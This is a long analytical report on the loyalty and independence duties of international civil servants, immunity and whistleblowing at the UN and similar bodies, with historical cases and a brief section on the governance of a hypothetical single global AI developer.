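# Staff loyalty, independence oaths and whistleblowing in international civil services

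## Who international civil servants are and what it takes to check a leader

An international civil servant works for an intergovernmental organisation, a body that states create by treaty, and owes official duties to that organisation, not to any state. The inspectors, economists, translators and lawyers employed by the United Nations (UN), the World Health Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency are all international civil servants, whatever their nationality. On appointment they make a declaration of office, often called the oath, promising loyalty to the organisation and independence from governments.

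That promise deals mainly with the danger that a government will treat its citizens inside the organisation as its agents. Another danger is that the organisation's leader will steal, hide a crime or turn the organisation to private ends, and the staff may be the only people who know. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Whether whistleblowers can restrain a leader depends a good deal on who can appoint, instruct and remove whom.

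### The parts of the organisation

In most intergovernmental organisations, member states set up and fund the organisation and make decisions together in a governing body, such as an assembly, council or board. An executive head, with a title such as secretary-general or director-general, answers to the governing body and runs the secretariat, the permanent staff. The UN's executive head is the Secretary-General. Its two most important governing bodies are the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, and the Security Council, which has ten elected members and five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France) that can each veto a decision.

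Under Article 97, in *Chapter XV*, of the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council. Governments nominate the candidates, who supply a vision statement and disclose how they finance their campaigns, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. In practice the choice lies with the Council. A candidate needs nine of its fifteen votes, and opposition from a single permanent member is fatal, as the count in Cyprus Mail's *Grynspan tops UN SG straw poll, two permanent members vote against* (2026) makes plain. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the Council's tenth secret straw poll with eleven votes in favour and four against, but two of the four came from permanent members. By 4 December 2026 the Council still had no agreed successor to António Guterres, whose ten years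 in office were to end that month, ABC News reported in *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The Charter has no provision for such a deadlock, as Massoud (2026) notes in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*

The Secretary-General appoints everyone else, under regulations that the General Assembly establishes. Those regulations contain only broad principles, and the Secretary-General writes and enforces the detailed staff rules, according to the United Nations' *Staff Regulations and Rules* (2018). Staff who might need to report the Secretary-General therefore work under many rules that the Secretary-General wrote.

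The governing bodies entrust tasks to the Secretary-General, who directs the staff. Article 100 of the Charter bars the Secretary-General and the staff from taking instructions from any government. An ambassador therefore has no authority to give a UN official an order, but can help decide what the Secretary-General must do by voting in the Assembly or the Council. Under the United Nations' *Standards of conduct for the international civil service*, the code of behaviour for staff across the UN system, the secretariat's main function is likewise to assist the legislative bodies and carry out their decisions, and the executive head directs and controls its work. The International Civil Service Commission, the UN body that drew up the code, adopted a revised version in 2025 and sent it to the General Assembly for approval, according to *Human Resources questions* (2025), a board paper from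 the International Training Centre of the ILO, the training arm of the UN's labour agency. References to the standards below are to that version.

The Secretary-General can dismiss a member of staff, but Chapter XV of the UN Charter has no clause on removing a Secretary-General. Member states have two cruder tools, denying a second term and withholding money. In 2014 the United States made 15 per cent of its contribution depend on UN agencies' progress in adopting best practice on whistleblower protection, as Maslen (2021) recounts in *Whistleblower protection at the United Nations*, a review for the anti-corruption group Transparency International. Staff have no such tools, and under the standards of conduct it is "entirely improper" for them to lobby government representatives to reverse an unfavourable decision about their own status.

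### Immunity and who may waive it

In most countries, the law is another check on the head of a large employer. A dismissed accountant can sue, a prosecutor can have the office searched, and a judge can order the employer to hand over its files. At an international organisation, immunity prevents most of these actions. This legal protection keeps the organisation, and its staff's official acts, out of national courts unless someone with the authority waives it.

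The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946) makes the UN, its property and its assets immune from every form of legal process. The UN's premises and archives are inviolable, so police may not enter uninvited and courts may not compel it to produce documents. Its officials are immune for anything they say, write or do in their official capacity. This immunity does not cover private conduct, such as not paying rent, except for the Secretary-General and the Assistant Secretaries-General, who have the broader immunity of diplomats.

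The Secretary-General has the right and the duty to waive an official's immunity when, in the Secretary-General's opinion, the immunity would impede the course of justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. The Security Council decides whether to waive the Secretary-General's own immunity, and the Convention gives it the right to do so but not the duty. Any of the five permanent members could veto a waiver and so keep a Secretary-General accused of a crime out of court.

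States had good reason to agree to these terms. UN staff work in countries whose governments they may displease, and a government that could prosecute the writer of a critical report, or seize the notes behind it, could influence what staff write. Immunity protects honest officials from that pressure, but the same clauses also protect a dishonest superior from an official who tries to hold them to account.

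A UN employee in Geneva who believes her director dismissed her for reporting fraud cannot sue the UN in a Swiss court, because the organisation is immune. She cannot sue the director either, who is immune for official acts such as signing a dismissal letter. The emails that might prove her case are part of the UN's archives, which are inviolable. Even if the UN waived its immunity and lost, no bailiff could seize its property to pay her, because under the Convention a waiver never extends to execution. Her remaining recourse is an internal tribunal, a court that international organisations set up for their own staff's employment disputes.

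According to Maslen, UN staff have little or no recourse to any country's whistleblower laws, and anyone who punishes them for whistleblowing does not face the legal sanctions a national court could impose. An organisation's leaders also have a say in whether a case reaches state authorities, and when one does, states are often reluctant to prosecute international civil servants. An insider who wants to stop a leader therefore has to rely largely on what the organisation itself provides.

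### Refusing, reporting and resigning

Insiders restrain a leader by refusing an order, reporting it, or resigning in public. Each act works differently and has its own drawbacks.

An insider who refuses an order can stop or at least slow misconduct that depends on their work, without having to persuade anyone else. But the United Nations standards rarely permit this. International civil servants must follow instructions. Those who doubt that an instruction is consistent with the Charter or the rules should consult their supervisor, and if the two cannot agree, they may ask for the instruction in writing. They may then contest it through the proper channels, but "any challenge should not delay carrying out the instruction". They may refuse outright only if an instruction is manifestly inconsistent with their official functions or threatens someone's safety. That plainly covers an order to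 beat a witness, but probably not an order to approve an odd-looking payment, which may be shown to be illegal only after an investigation, when the money has already gone. Asking for a written order is still useful, because it leaves evidence and forces the superior to take responsibility by name.

Reporting passes information from staff who lack the power to stop a leader to someone who has it, but does not itself withhold their cooperation. The standards require staff to report any breach of the organisation's regulations and rules to the official or office responsible for acting on it, and give anyone who does so in good faith a right to protection against retaliation. The weakness of reporting is that it relies on the recipient to act. Until then, the order stands, and the employee who reported it may have to keep carrying it out.

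An employee who resigns in public withdraws her labour for good and tells outsiders that something is wrong, which can matter a great deal when she is senior and well known. She also loses her salary and all further access to the evidence. She is still not fully free to speak, because under the standards the duty not to divulge confidential information continues after service ends. She can announce that she could not in conscience stay, but publishing the confidential memo that made her leave would break the rules.

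Serving staff may say much less. The standards prohibit them from criticising their own organisation publicly or using the media to influence its policy, and direct dissent to internal channels. A circular to UN staff during the 2026 contest for Secretary-General suggests that the organisation reads such duties strictly. It warned that even implicit public support for a candidate might appear inconsistent with the independence of an international civil servant, and that a disclaimer about speaking in a personal capacity was no defence, according to Global Issues' *UN Staff Advised to Keep Off Campaign for New Secretary-General* (2026). Staff who accused a sitting Secretary-General of wrongdoing online could hardly expect more leniency.

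### Five conditions for a working check

Insiders can check a leader by any of these acts only if the following five conditions all hold. The conditions are this report's own framework, not a standard list from the literature.

1. Staff owe a duty to something other than the leader.
2. They can see the misconduct.
3. They can tell someone able to act.
4. They can withstand reprisal.
5. The leader cannot do without them.

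An invented case shows what each one contributes. The director-general of a small agency that ships grain to famine areas orders a procurement officer to give a transport contract, without inviting bids, to a company owned by the director-general's brother. The agency's financial rules forbid this.

The officer has grounds to object because her declaration of office binds her to the agency and its rules. If she had sworn loyalty to the director-general himself, she would have no grounds to refuse his order. She also has to notice that something is wrong, which she does because she handles the company's registration papers and recognises the surname. If the director-general had shown one clerk only the price and another only the delivery dates, neither would have had reason for alarm.

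What a staff member knows about a leader's misconduct is of little use unless it reaches someone with power over him. Her report may lead to his suspension if the agency's investigators answer to the governing body, but it will go no further if they answer to him. Her contract runs out in March, and he signs the renewals. She may well keep quiet unless someone can overrule him on the renewal, or she has savings or another job to go to.

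Finally, the director-general has to need the procurement officer's cooperation. If only a procurement officer can release the payment and her colleagues also refuse, the brother is not paid. But if the director-general can sign in her place or find one colleague who will, her refusal only briefly delays the contract.

The leader's need for staff matters most when they refuse to cooperate, because refusal checks him only to the extent that he needs the labour they withhold. A whistleblower's report can succeed even if the whistleblower is easy to replace, provided the governing body has some way to stop the leader. It might vote to suspend him, after which the bank rejects his signature and the guards take his pass. The vote works only because the bank and the guards comply with it, so the leader still depends on other people, and the report succeeds by reaching those who can turn them against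 him. Similarly, a public resignation achieves little unless a government, court or donor that hears of it has some hold on the leader.

### A single global AI developer

A single global AI developer would be an international body with the only lawful right to build the most advanced AI. None exists, though writers have proposed international AI projects of various kinds. The conduct of its leaders would matter more than that of the grain agency's director-general because they might become more powerful than everyone who could stop them. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, argues that whoever governs the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would by default decide how the AI behaves. If AI then improved very fast, the project could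 gain so large a lead that it became a de facto world government, able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army quickly or disarm other powers without bloodshed. Forethought calls these examples speculative and says that nobody knows how fast or how concentrated such progress would be. It also considers shared control a safeguard, since several governments inside a project can oppose one that turns authoritarian. But a coalition would have more military and economic power than any one country, could contain the entire supply chain for advanced chips, and would leave fewer rivals outside to threaten it. Banks, police forces and donor governments can each cut off a crooked head of a grain agency. The leaders of a global AI monopoly might reach a point where no outside body could do the same, and restraint would then have to come from other people inside the project, including its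 staff.

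## Writing the duty of independence into the Charter and the oath

The procurement officer at the grain agency could object to her director-general's order because she had promised to serve the agency, not him. States devised that promise to stop governments from using their own nationals inside a secretariat, not to guard against bad leaders. The texts therefore cover orders from outside the organisation precisely, but orders from its leadership only loosely.

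### From national clerks to an international oath

Before the First World War, the staff of most international bodies answered to a national government. According to *The international civil service* (Tavadian, 2024), a Leiden University doctoral thesis, Swiss authorities supervised the offices of the telegraph, postal and copyright unions, and officials of the nineteenth-century river commissions took instructions from their own governments. The International Institute of Agriculture, founded in 1905, forbade its staff to take instructions from their governments, but the written ban was evidently not enough. Of its 53 employees, 42 were Italian, and the Italian government in effect controlled its policies and personnel.

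The League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War founded in 1919, nearly had separate national staffs. *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, a lecture Dag Hammarskjöld gave at Oxford in 1961 as the UN's second Secretary-General, describes an early plan for nine national secretaries, each with a national staff, who would take turns serving the League's Council. Eric Drummond, the British civil servant whom the Treaty of Versailles named as the League's first Secretary-General, wanted a single staff answerable to him. He argued that governments would negotiate better if impartial experts had first set out the problem, and that only people who served all the members could carry out decisions without national bias.

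Arthur Balfour, Britain's member of the Council, put Drummond's view into a report that the Council adopted in 1920. He wrote that once appointed, members of the secretariat "are no longer the servants of the country of which they are citizens" and serve only the League. He also proposed that they accept no honours from any country for their work while in post, in case this weakened their sense of whom they worked for.

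The duty of independence had a weak legal basis in the League of Nations. The Covenant, the League's founding treaty, did not mention the independence of staff, and it required the Council, a body of governments, to approve their appointments. The duty rested on staff regulations, which from 1922 made officials responsible to the Secretary-General alone. In 1932 the League added a declaration for every official to sign. In it, they promised to carry out their functions "in all loyalty, discretion and conscience", to act only in the League's interests, and not to ask for or take orders from a government or anyone else outside the secretariat.

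The League adopted a separate provision that year on the loyalty of the Secretary-General. Drummond was about to retire, and Tavadian infers that he doubted his successor's allegiances. Drummond's French deputy, Joseph Avenol, got the post because the powers had an unwritten understanding that a Frenchman would come next, although Drummond had advised the British foreign secretary against appointing him. Avenol was the first executive head to take office under a written duty of loyalty. He broke that duty in 1940, after German troops occupied Paris, when he proposed to senior colleagues that they work with Hitler to unite Europe and drive England out of it. He also expelled the League's British officials and privately pledged his allegiance to Marshal Pétain, the head of the French government that collaborated with Germany.

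### Article 100, clause by clause

The drafters of the UN Charter moved the duty of independence from the staff regulations into the treaty. Accounts differ on who proposed this at the San Francisco conference of 1945. Hammarskjöld credited the four sponsoring powers (China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States), while Tavadian credits Canada, New Zealand and Uruguay. Both report that the delegates accepted it unanimously.

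Article 100 of the United Nations Charter has two paragraphs, one for the staff and one for the states. The first opens by forbidding the Secretary-General and the staff, "in the performance of their duties", to seek or receive instructions from any government or other authority outside the organisation.

The opening words limit the ban on outside instructions to official work, which leaves a gap for espionage. In 1978 the FBI arrested two Soviet employees of the UN, one of them a human resources officer, who were trying to obtain US Navy documents on anti-submarine warfare. Tavadian observes that a spy working in human resources may take no outside instructions on personnel matters, and may do the job well because that is good cover. He therefore classes espionage as a breach of loyalty more than of independence.

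"Seek or receive" covers officials who ask an ambassador what to do and officials who do what an ambassador demands. Read literally, "receive" would put staff in breach whenever a diplomat telephoned with an order. The UN's staff regulations use "accept", which is more sensible. "Any government" includes the official's own, the host country's and a large donor's. "Any other authority" extends the ban to companies, churches and political parties.

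The word "external" matters most to anyone hoping that staff will restrain a leader. The ban does not cover an order from the Secretary-General, because that order is internal, even if the Secretary-General is only passing on what a government wants.

The paragraph's other sentence tells staff to refrain from any action that might reflect on their position as international officials "responsible only to the Organization". An official can break this rule without taking instructions from anyone, which matters because people can favour their own country unprompted. In 2017 a UN Under-Secretary-General, formerly a Chinese diplomat, ordered a Uighur activist out of a UN forum on indigenous issues. Tavadian recounts that he later told Chinese state television that on matters of Chinese sovereignty and security, "we will undoubtedly defend our country's interests". Whether or not Beijing had instructed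 him, such conduct reflects on his position. But the rule is vague. A great deal of behaviour "might reflect" on an official's position, including a justified public complaint about the boss, and the boss is the first to decide whether it does.

In the second paragraph, each member state promises to respect the "exclusively international character" of the Secretary-General's and the staff's work, and not to try to influence how they do it. A government breaks this promise even if its attempt fails. The promise was new in 1945. No legal instrument had obliged the League's members to leave its staff alone, and Hammarskjöld traced the change to the pressure that Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany had put on their nationals at the League.

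Article 100 sets no penalty for breaching these duties. The Secretary-General can discipline staff who take orders from a government, but the article has no procedure for dealing with a Secretary-General who does so or a government that gives the orders. An official under pressure from a government cannot enforce the states' promise herself because, on Tavadian's analysis, states owe such duties to the organisation and to one another, not to individual employees. She has to report the pressure to her employer and hope that it protests. An executive head who needs that government's vote for a second term has a reason not to protest.

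### The hiring standard and the present declaration

Article 101 requires the Secretary-General, in choosing the staff who take on this duty, to give paramount consideration to securing "the highest standards of efficiency, competence, and integrity", with due regard to recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible. Hammarskjöld read this as putting merit ahead of geography, and insisted that the drafters never meant geographical spread to give each ideology its own representatives.

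Integrity is the part of the standard that is relevant to restraining a leader. The UN's staff regulations define it to include probity, impartiality, fairness, honesty and truthfulness. These qualities are desirable in someone who might have to refuse a bad order, but they are hard to detect in an interview, and a dishonest executive head who controls appointments has little reason to look for them.

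New staff then make the declaration of office in regulation 1.1(b) of the Staff Regulations. They promise to exercise their functions "in all loyalty, discretion and conscience", to regulate their conduct with only the interests of the United Nations in view, and not to seek or accept instructions about their duties from any government or other source outside the organisation. They also promise to respect the obligations set out in the Staff Regulations and Rules.

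Most of this wording repeats the League's declaration of 1932, with one important change. League officials renounced instructions from outside the *secretariat*, while UN officials renounce instructions from outside the *organisation*. Even an order from the League's own Council would therefore have counted as external, whereas the General Assembly and the Security Council are part of the UN and their decisions bind the staff's work. Those decisions still reach the staff through the Secretary-General. As Hammarskjöld recalled, the commission that prepared the UN's launch in 1945 held that the Secretary-General alone answers to those bodies for the secretariat's work, and that all officials must recognise the Secretary-General's exclusive authority.

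The second promise has no counterpart in the League's text. Because the Secretary-General writes the detailed staff rules, staff swear to some obligations that the Secretary-General can revise. The declaration does not mention the Charter. An official who wants to invoke the Charter against her superior therefore has to argue that obeying it is in the interests of the United Nations. She would surely be right, but her superior may have a different view of those interests.

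### Khrushchev's objection and Hammarskjöld's answer

All these texts rest on the assumption that a person can put national loyalties aside at work. The Soviet Union attacked that assumption in 1960, in a quarrel over the Congo. In July the Security Council had authorised Hammarskjöld to give the Congolese government military assistance. The government then split into rival authorities, each of which claimed to be legitimate and had backers among the UN's members. The resolution gave no guidance on which to assist, so Hammarskjöld had to act on his own reading of it, and Moscow accused him of bias.

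In September the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked the General Assembly to replace the single Secretary-General with three people, one each for the Western powers, the socialist states and the neutral countries. He gave his reason in an interview with the American columnist Walter Lippmann, which Hammarskjöld quoted at the start of his Oxford lecture in May 1961, saying that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". Lippmann took him to mean that no official could be impartial in so divided a world. On that view, a single Secretary-General would always serve one side, even if he sincerely denied it, and the fair arrangement would be to give every side a share of the office.

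Hammarskjöld replied that his critics were confusing two meanings of "neutrality". If it meant never taking a stand on a political question, the Charter ruled it out. Article 98 lets the Assembly and the Council give the Secretary-General political tasks, and Article 99 lets the Secretary-General bring threats to peace before the Council on his own initiative. The League's secretariat could avoid controversy because it only prepared and carried out other people's decisions, but a Secretary-General with a vague mandate and a deadlocked Council had to make political choices himself. In the Congo, even doing nothing would have helped some parties and harmed others.

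The neutrality he defended meant acting free of influence from any national or group interest. He did not claim that officials have no sympathies or ideals, but he held that they must know their sympathies and check themselves "meticulously", as a judge must, so that these do not affect what they do. At a press conference two weeks later he half accepted Khrushchev's phrase, saying that "there is no neutral man, but there is, if you have integrity, neutral action".

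Hammarskjöld also explained how officials can rely less on personal judgement. He said they should look first to the decisions of the governing bodies, then to the Charter and accepted principles of law, and report back as fully as they can. He consulted governments privately through their missions in New York, and set up advisory committees for the Congo and for the UN force in Egypt that included states with opposing interests. The San Francisco conference had already rejected a "Cabinet system" that would have shared the Secretary-General's responsibilities among several people.

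Hammarskjöld was more convincing than Khrushchev about psychology. People with strong opinions do referee matches and try cases fairly, which would be impossible if Khrushchev's premise were true. But the comparison with judges helps Hammarskjöld less than it seems to, because the parties can ask a judge to step aside, and a judge who fails to set aside his own views may face an appeal. Hammarskjöld's Secretary-General examines his own conscience, and a government that distrusts the result can do little except complain. Hammarskjöld admitted that the matter was ultimately "a question of integrity".

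The Soviet Union also did much to make its own claim that international officials were partisan true. According to Tavadian, Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet Under-Secretary-General who sought asylum in 1978, disclosed that half the Soviet nationals working for the UN in New York and Geneva were intelligence officers or had intelligence assignments. That is evidence of how one state treated its nationals, but it does not establish that officials whose governments left them alone were partisan too.

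The Assembly never adopted the three-man executive, but the proposal exposed a conflict between independence from governments and checks on the secretariat's head, which independence clauses cannot remove. Three heads from rival blocs would have watched each other closely, so none could easily have used the secretariat for private ends. They would also have been agents of their blocs, and might have agreed on very little. A single head whose staff answer only to him is much freer of governments, but fewer people are in a position to stop him if he abuses his power.

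### The standards of conduct revised in 2025

The Charter and the declaration are too short to guide staff through particular cases, so the standards of conduct provide more detail. An advisory board of nine experts first issued the standards in 1954. According to Tavadian, they were not binding at first, but the UN later turned much of their content into binding staff rules, and its tribunals have relied on them. New editions followed in 1986, 2001 and 2012, according to UN Today's *What the ICSC standards of conduct mean for you* (ICSC stands for International Civil Service Commission).

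The 2025 revision goes further than Article 100 on independence by requiring staff to consider how others may perceive their conduct. They are not "in any sense" representatives of governments, and this applies equally to officials on secondment. Staff may keep their political views, but they do not have a private person's freedom to take sides publicly on controversial matters, including on social media.

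The standards require staff to be loyal to the whole UN system, not only to the agency that employs them. An international outlook also requires loyalty to the objectives and purposes set out in the organisations' legal instruments. Staff must report breaches of the rules and have a right to protection when they do. The revision adds that organisations should also prohibit reprisals that fall outside their definition of retaliation.

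According to the International Training Centre of the ILO, the subjects that changed include racism, sexual harassment, sexual exploitation and abuse, emerging technologies, social media and data privacy. The core of the relationship between staff and superiors did not change. The 2012 edition already contained the procedure for doubtful instructions and the duty to report.

Two new paragraphs do affect dissent. Staff may now publicly support positions that their executive head has taken, including on human rights, provided that what they say is consistent with the head's own statements. Staff who disagree with the head, or who think that the organisation should speak out when it has not, should have an opportunity to say so, provided that they do it respectfully and "solely through designated internal channels". Giving dissenters a recognised channel is an improvement, but it also means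 that the public will hear only from staff who agree with the head.

The General Assembly approved the revised standards with effect from 1 January 2026 and asked the commission for an addition to them, according to FICSA's *Resolution from the UNGA on the Common System*, a notice from a federation of staff associations. The commission now lists the text as the 2026 edition in ICSC's *Standards of conduct* (2026). The Assembly's vote adopts the text for the UN itself, including its funds and programmes; the United Nations Population Fund, for instance, has posted it for its staff. Specialised agencies such as the World Health Organization decide on adoption through their own governing bodies, and the commission recommended the revision to each of these separately. In November 2025, for example, the management of the ILO's training centre asked its board to approve the revised text on condition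 that the General Assembly did so too.

### To whom staff owe the duty

Nearly all international organisations have rules of this kind. Tavadian compared the founding texts and staff rules of 35 organisations, from NATO to the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna, and found a duty of independence in all of them and a duty of loyalty in 33. It is less clear whether staff owe that loyalty to the member states, the executive head, the organisation or its founding treaty.

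Tavadian argues that staff do not owe their official duties directly to member states. Governments do benefit when staff obey local laws and stay out of politics, but he says these duties appear in staff rules because the *organisation* wants to avoid friction with governments. National laws do not normally impose them on international officials as a special class. If staff owed their official duties directly to a state, that state could enforce them in its own courts, and the threat of a lawsuit would give it the hold over staff that independence is supposed to remove. He therefore describes the relationship as a line rather than a triangle, with the organisation as a buffer between states and staff.

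The argument works well against any single government but less well against all of them together because, as the standards acknowledge, member states collectively make up the organisation. When the General Assembly adopts a policy, staff cannot dismiss it as foreign interference.

The executive head has a stronger claim to staff loyalty than any government. Staff take the head's instructions, must defend decisions they dislike, and present the head's position rather than their own when they address a governing body. These duties concern the chain of command, but the advisory board of 1954 described loyalty as loyalty to the organisation's objectives and purposes "as set forth in its constitution", and the present standards use much the same idea. Tavadian also cites two French writers, Alain Plantey and François Loriot, who distinguish loyalty from allegiance, by which they mean subordination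 to a sovereign or a nation, whereas an international official's organisation is an employer.

On the best reading of the texts, staff owe the duty to the organisation as its founding treaty defines it, and obey the executive head because the treaty puts that person in charge. The duty is therefore owed to something other than the leader, which on paper meets the first of the five conditions for a working check.

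The distinction is hard to apply in practice because somebody has to decide what the organisation's interests are, and usually the executive head does. In 2009, for example, the Secretary-General appointed Peter Galbraith, an American, as deputy head of the UN mission in Afghanistan. Galbraith believed that the mission had to make sure the Afghan electoral commission behaved honestly in that year's election, but his superior thought that the UN should not interfere in the commission's work. After reports of widespread fraud, Galbraith told an American newspaper that he had wanted a harder line, and the Secretary-General ended his contract. The UN Dispute Tribunal, the internal tribunal that hears such cases first, upheld the decision in 2013, reasoning that a mission could keep to a single policy only if its senior people fully trusted one another and worked together.

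Tavadian concludes that officials can breach their duty of loyalty even when they are convinced they are acting for the organisation. Galbraith was a senior political appointee who went to the press, so we cannot infer from the ruling what would have happened to a junior official who objected internally. But the tribunal's reasoning does not depend on who was right about the fraud. Officials owe loyalty to the organisation, but they may still lose their jobs for disagreeing in public with the people who run it. Other tribunals have found officials disloyal for a book that opposed their employer's strategy and for public statements that disparaged their own institution.

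### An order that breaches the Charter

Suppose that a Secretary-General wants a second term, which any permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The ambassador of one permanent member tells him to cut a paragraph about that member's arms shipments from a report to the Council. He agrees and orders the official who drafted the report to delete the paragraph. She knows why because she was in the room. In this deliberately clear case, the ambassador has broken the second paragraph of Article 100 and the Secretary-General has broken the first.

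Her declaration of office supports refusing. She promised to act with only the interests of the United Nations in view, and hiding evidence from the Council to win one man another term does not serve those interests. Her promise to accept no outside instructions helps her less, because the ambassador instructed the Secretary-General, while her order comes from her own chief, who is inside the organisation. She could argue that the order is a government's instruction passed on through her chief, but the wording of the declaration neither confirms nor excludes that reading.

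The duty to obey supports the opposite conclusion. The standards' procedure for doubtful instructions expressly covers doubts about whether an instruction is consistent with the Charter, so the drafters foresaw an order that might breach it. They still required staff to comply first and object afterwards.

The exception for orders that are manifestly inconsistent with an official's functions, or that threaten someone's safety, does not mention the Charter. Deleting a paragraph from a report is an ordinary part of a drafter's functions. She can argue that helping to breach the Charter is never part of a UN official's functions, and that this breach is manifest to anyone who heard the conversation. This is a good argument, but the standards do not include it or name anyone who could rule on it before her deadline. If she refuses and is wrong, she will have disobeyed a lawful order.

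If the ambassador had instead wanted the names of the witnesses behind the paragraph, and they lived within reach of his government, handing them over would threaten their safety, and she clearly should not follow the order. The text is clearest when someone may get hurt and least clear when the harm is to the organisation's honesty.

Something similar may have happened at the World Bank, which has its own treaty and staff rules. Outside investigators reported in 2021 that senior Chinese officials had pressed the Bank's leaders over China's place in a ranking of business regulation. According to Tavadian's account of the findings, Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, asked her team to look for ways to change the method so that China's score would not fall. Georgieva rejected the findings, and the board of the International Monetary Fund, which she led by then, declared full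 confidence in her. Regardless of her role, the investigators found that Bank officials had altered the data. Such a request would have looked like an instruction from their own management to the staff who changed the data.

The drafter in New York can still ask for the order in writing and record her objection in the official file. She must also report the breach, but the Council may receive the shorter version before anyone reads her report.

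## Hiring staff whom a home state cannot command

A UN official promises in her declaration of office to take no instructions from any government. Suppose she drafts a report on arms shipments, and her own country's ambassador puts pressure on her chief. The ambassador can do her career a great deal of harm if a ministry at home lent her to the UN and expects her back, but he can do little except complain if she won her post in an open examination and has a permanent contract. Her declaration is the same in either case, so an organisation that wants its staff to keep the promise has to look at how it hires them and what their governments can still do to them afterwards.

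### How governments keep hold of their nationals

A government can gain a hold over an official before she is hired, by proposing her for the job and lobbying for her, which leaves her in its debt. At the Italian-dominated International Institute of Agriculture, a government's approval was a formal condition of hiring its nationals, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *Between internationalism and integrity*. The UN has no such condition, but some governments came close to having one in practice. Theodor Meron, in *Staff of the United Nations Secretariat* (1976), observed that the UN appeared not to seriously consider East Europeans living abroad unless their governments had put them forward. He also described posts that states had successfully claimed as permanent "preserves". The usual sign of a preserve is that a senior post passes from one national of a country to the next.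 The General Assembly declared in 1980 that no post should be any state's exclusive preserve, but six years later a group of government experts could not reach consensus on how to put that into practice, according to a UN survey of how it applied Article 100 in the later 1980s.

In a secondment, a government lends an official to an international organisation for a fixed term and expects her to return. While she is away, her ministry decides what job she will return to, and it may ask for her back early. Secondment becomes a means of control when a government allows its nationals to serve only on secondment. Meron found that in the mid-1970s only one Soviet national in the UN Secretariat had a permanent appointment.

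Governments can also top up their nationals' pay or take part of it. A top-up makes the official partly the government's employee, while a deduction reminds her every month that she holds the job on the government's terms. The Soviet Union made its nationals hand over much of their UN salaries. Other governments have used the tax system. In the 1980s the Secretary-General complained of charges "designed to invade the salaries of officials", among them exit taxes, fees for work permits and contributions to emergency relief. The UN's staff regulations forbid staff to accept pay, gifts or honours from a government, with an exception for war service. In 1987 France wanted to make a staff member a knight of the Légion d'honneur for his earlier government service, and the UN's lawyers applied the rule and told him to wait until he had left the UN.

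Meron thought one American method of topping up salaries was less objectionable. The United States could pay an official the difference between her UN salary and what she would have earned at home, but only after she had left the organisation and returned to her government job, so she received nothing from the US government while she worked for the UN. But a payment that depends on going back gives her a reason to stay on good terms with her government.

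A government can keep control over an official's return and future career after the official leaves its employment. In September 2026 Tressa Rae Finerty, a career American diplomat, became deputy head of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, which had passed over Washington's preferred candidate, another American. US law restricts her contact with American officials now that she has left government, and in theory a breach could mean prison. Diplomats quoted in Khaleej Times' *Standoff with Trump administration sidelines UN refugee agency deputy, sources say* (2026) said that former US staff who join international bodies routinely receive waivers, but that she had not received one and had taken leave. Several of them saw this as retaliation for the agency's choice. The State Department said it could not comment on pending legal issues, so the motive is unproven. The dispute affects the agency because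 the deputy traditionally deals with the big donors. The United States gave it more than $800 million in 2025, nearly a quarter of its contributions.

A government can also coerce people within its territory more crudely, by arresting them, refusing them exit papers or conscripting them. In 1987, a state tried to conscript one of its nationals who worked for the UN's regional commission for western Asia. The UN's lawyers concluded that they had no legal ground to object, because the commission's agreement with that state made an exception for the state's nationals. The employee could expect unpaid leave until his military service or his contract ended. Around that time, the Secretary-General told the Assembly that staff stay independent only if they know the organisation will protect them from "prosecution, loss of freedom or death".

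Finally, governments ask for information, such as drafts, minutes of private meetings or the names of people who have complained about them. Emma Reilly's dispute with the UN human rights office concerned activists' names given to China. Such requests are hard to detect because a copied document leaves the original in place. Staff can also bring a government's material into the organization. One staff member gave colleagues a government's unofficial proposal without saying where it came from, and the Secretary-General censured him in writing. The UN Administrative Tribunal, which heard UN staff disputes until 2009, upheld the censure, citing Article 100.

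### The American loyalty investigations

Political screening combines several of these holds, since a government that examines its nationals' opinions can use the results to block an appointment or demand a dismissal. The best-known case began in 1952, when a US Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury in New York were looking for Communists among the UN's American staff. Some of those questioned invoked their Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves.

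Trygve Lie, the UN's first Secretary-General, asked three outside jurists for advice. They reported in November 1952 that he should neither hire nor keep anyone he had reasonable grounds to believe had engaged, was engaging or was *likely to engage* in subversive activities against the host country. Such a test lets an employer dismiss people for what they might do, based on information that will mostly have come from the host country's own police. Lie dismissed Americans who had refused to answer questions, including permanent staff.

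In January 1953 President Truman signed Executive Order 10422, which made the arrangement permanent. American investigators would examine US citizens who worked for the UN or had applied to, and would send the Secretary-General their findings on each person's loyalty to the United States. The Secretary-General still formally decided whom to employ. But if they reported doubts, he knew that the UN's largest contributor distrusted the person, and he had no investigators of his own to check the claim.

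The dismissed staff appealed to the Administrative Tribunal, which found for eleven of them in August 1953. The Secretary-General could summarily dismiss permanent staff for serious misconduct, but the tribunal held that using a constitutional right did not qualify. Most of those on temporary contracts lost, because he had much wider discretion over them. Dag Hammarskjöld, who had by then succeeded Lie, declined to take back the staff the tribunal wanted reinstated, and the tribunal set compensation instead.

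The awards came to about $180,000, and the United States led a group of members that did not want to pay. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, whether it could refuse. In July 1954 the Court answered, by nine votes to three, that it could not. The Assembly had created the tribunal as a real court whose judgments bound the organisation, and had kept no power to overrule them. This protected the awards from the government that had wanted the dismissals, but it did not protect the jobs. The Assembly had meanwhile given the Secretary-General a new power to dismiss permanent staff who fell short of the Charter's standard of integrity.

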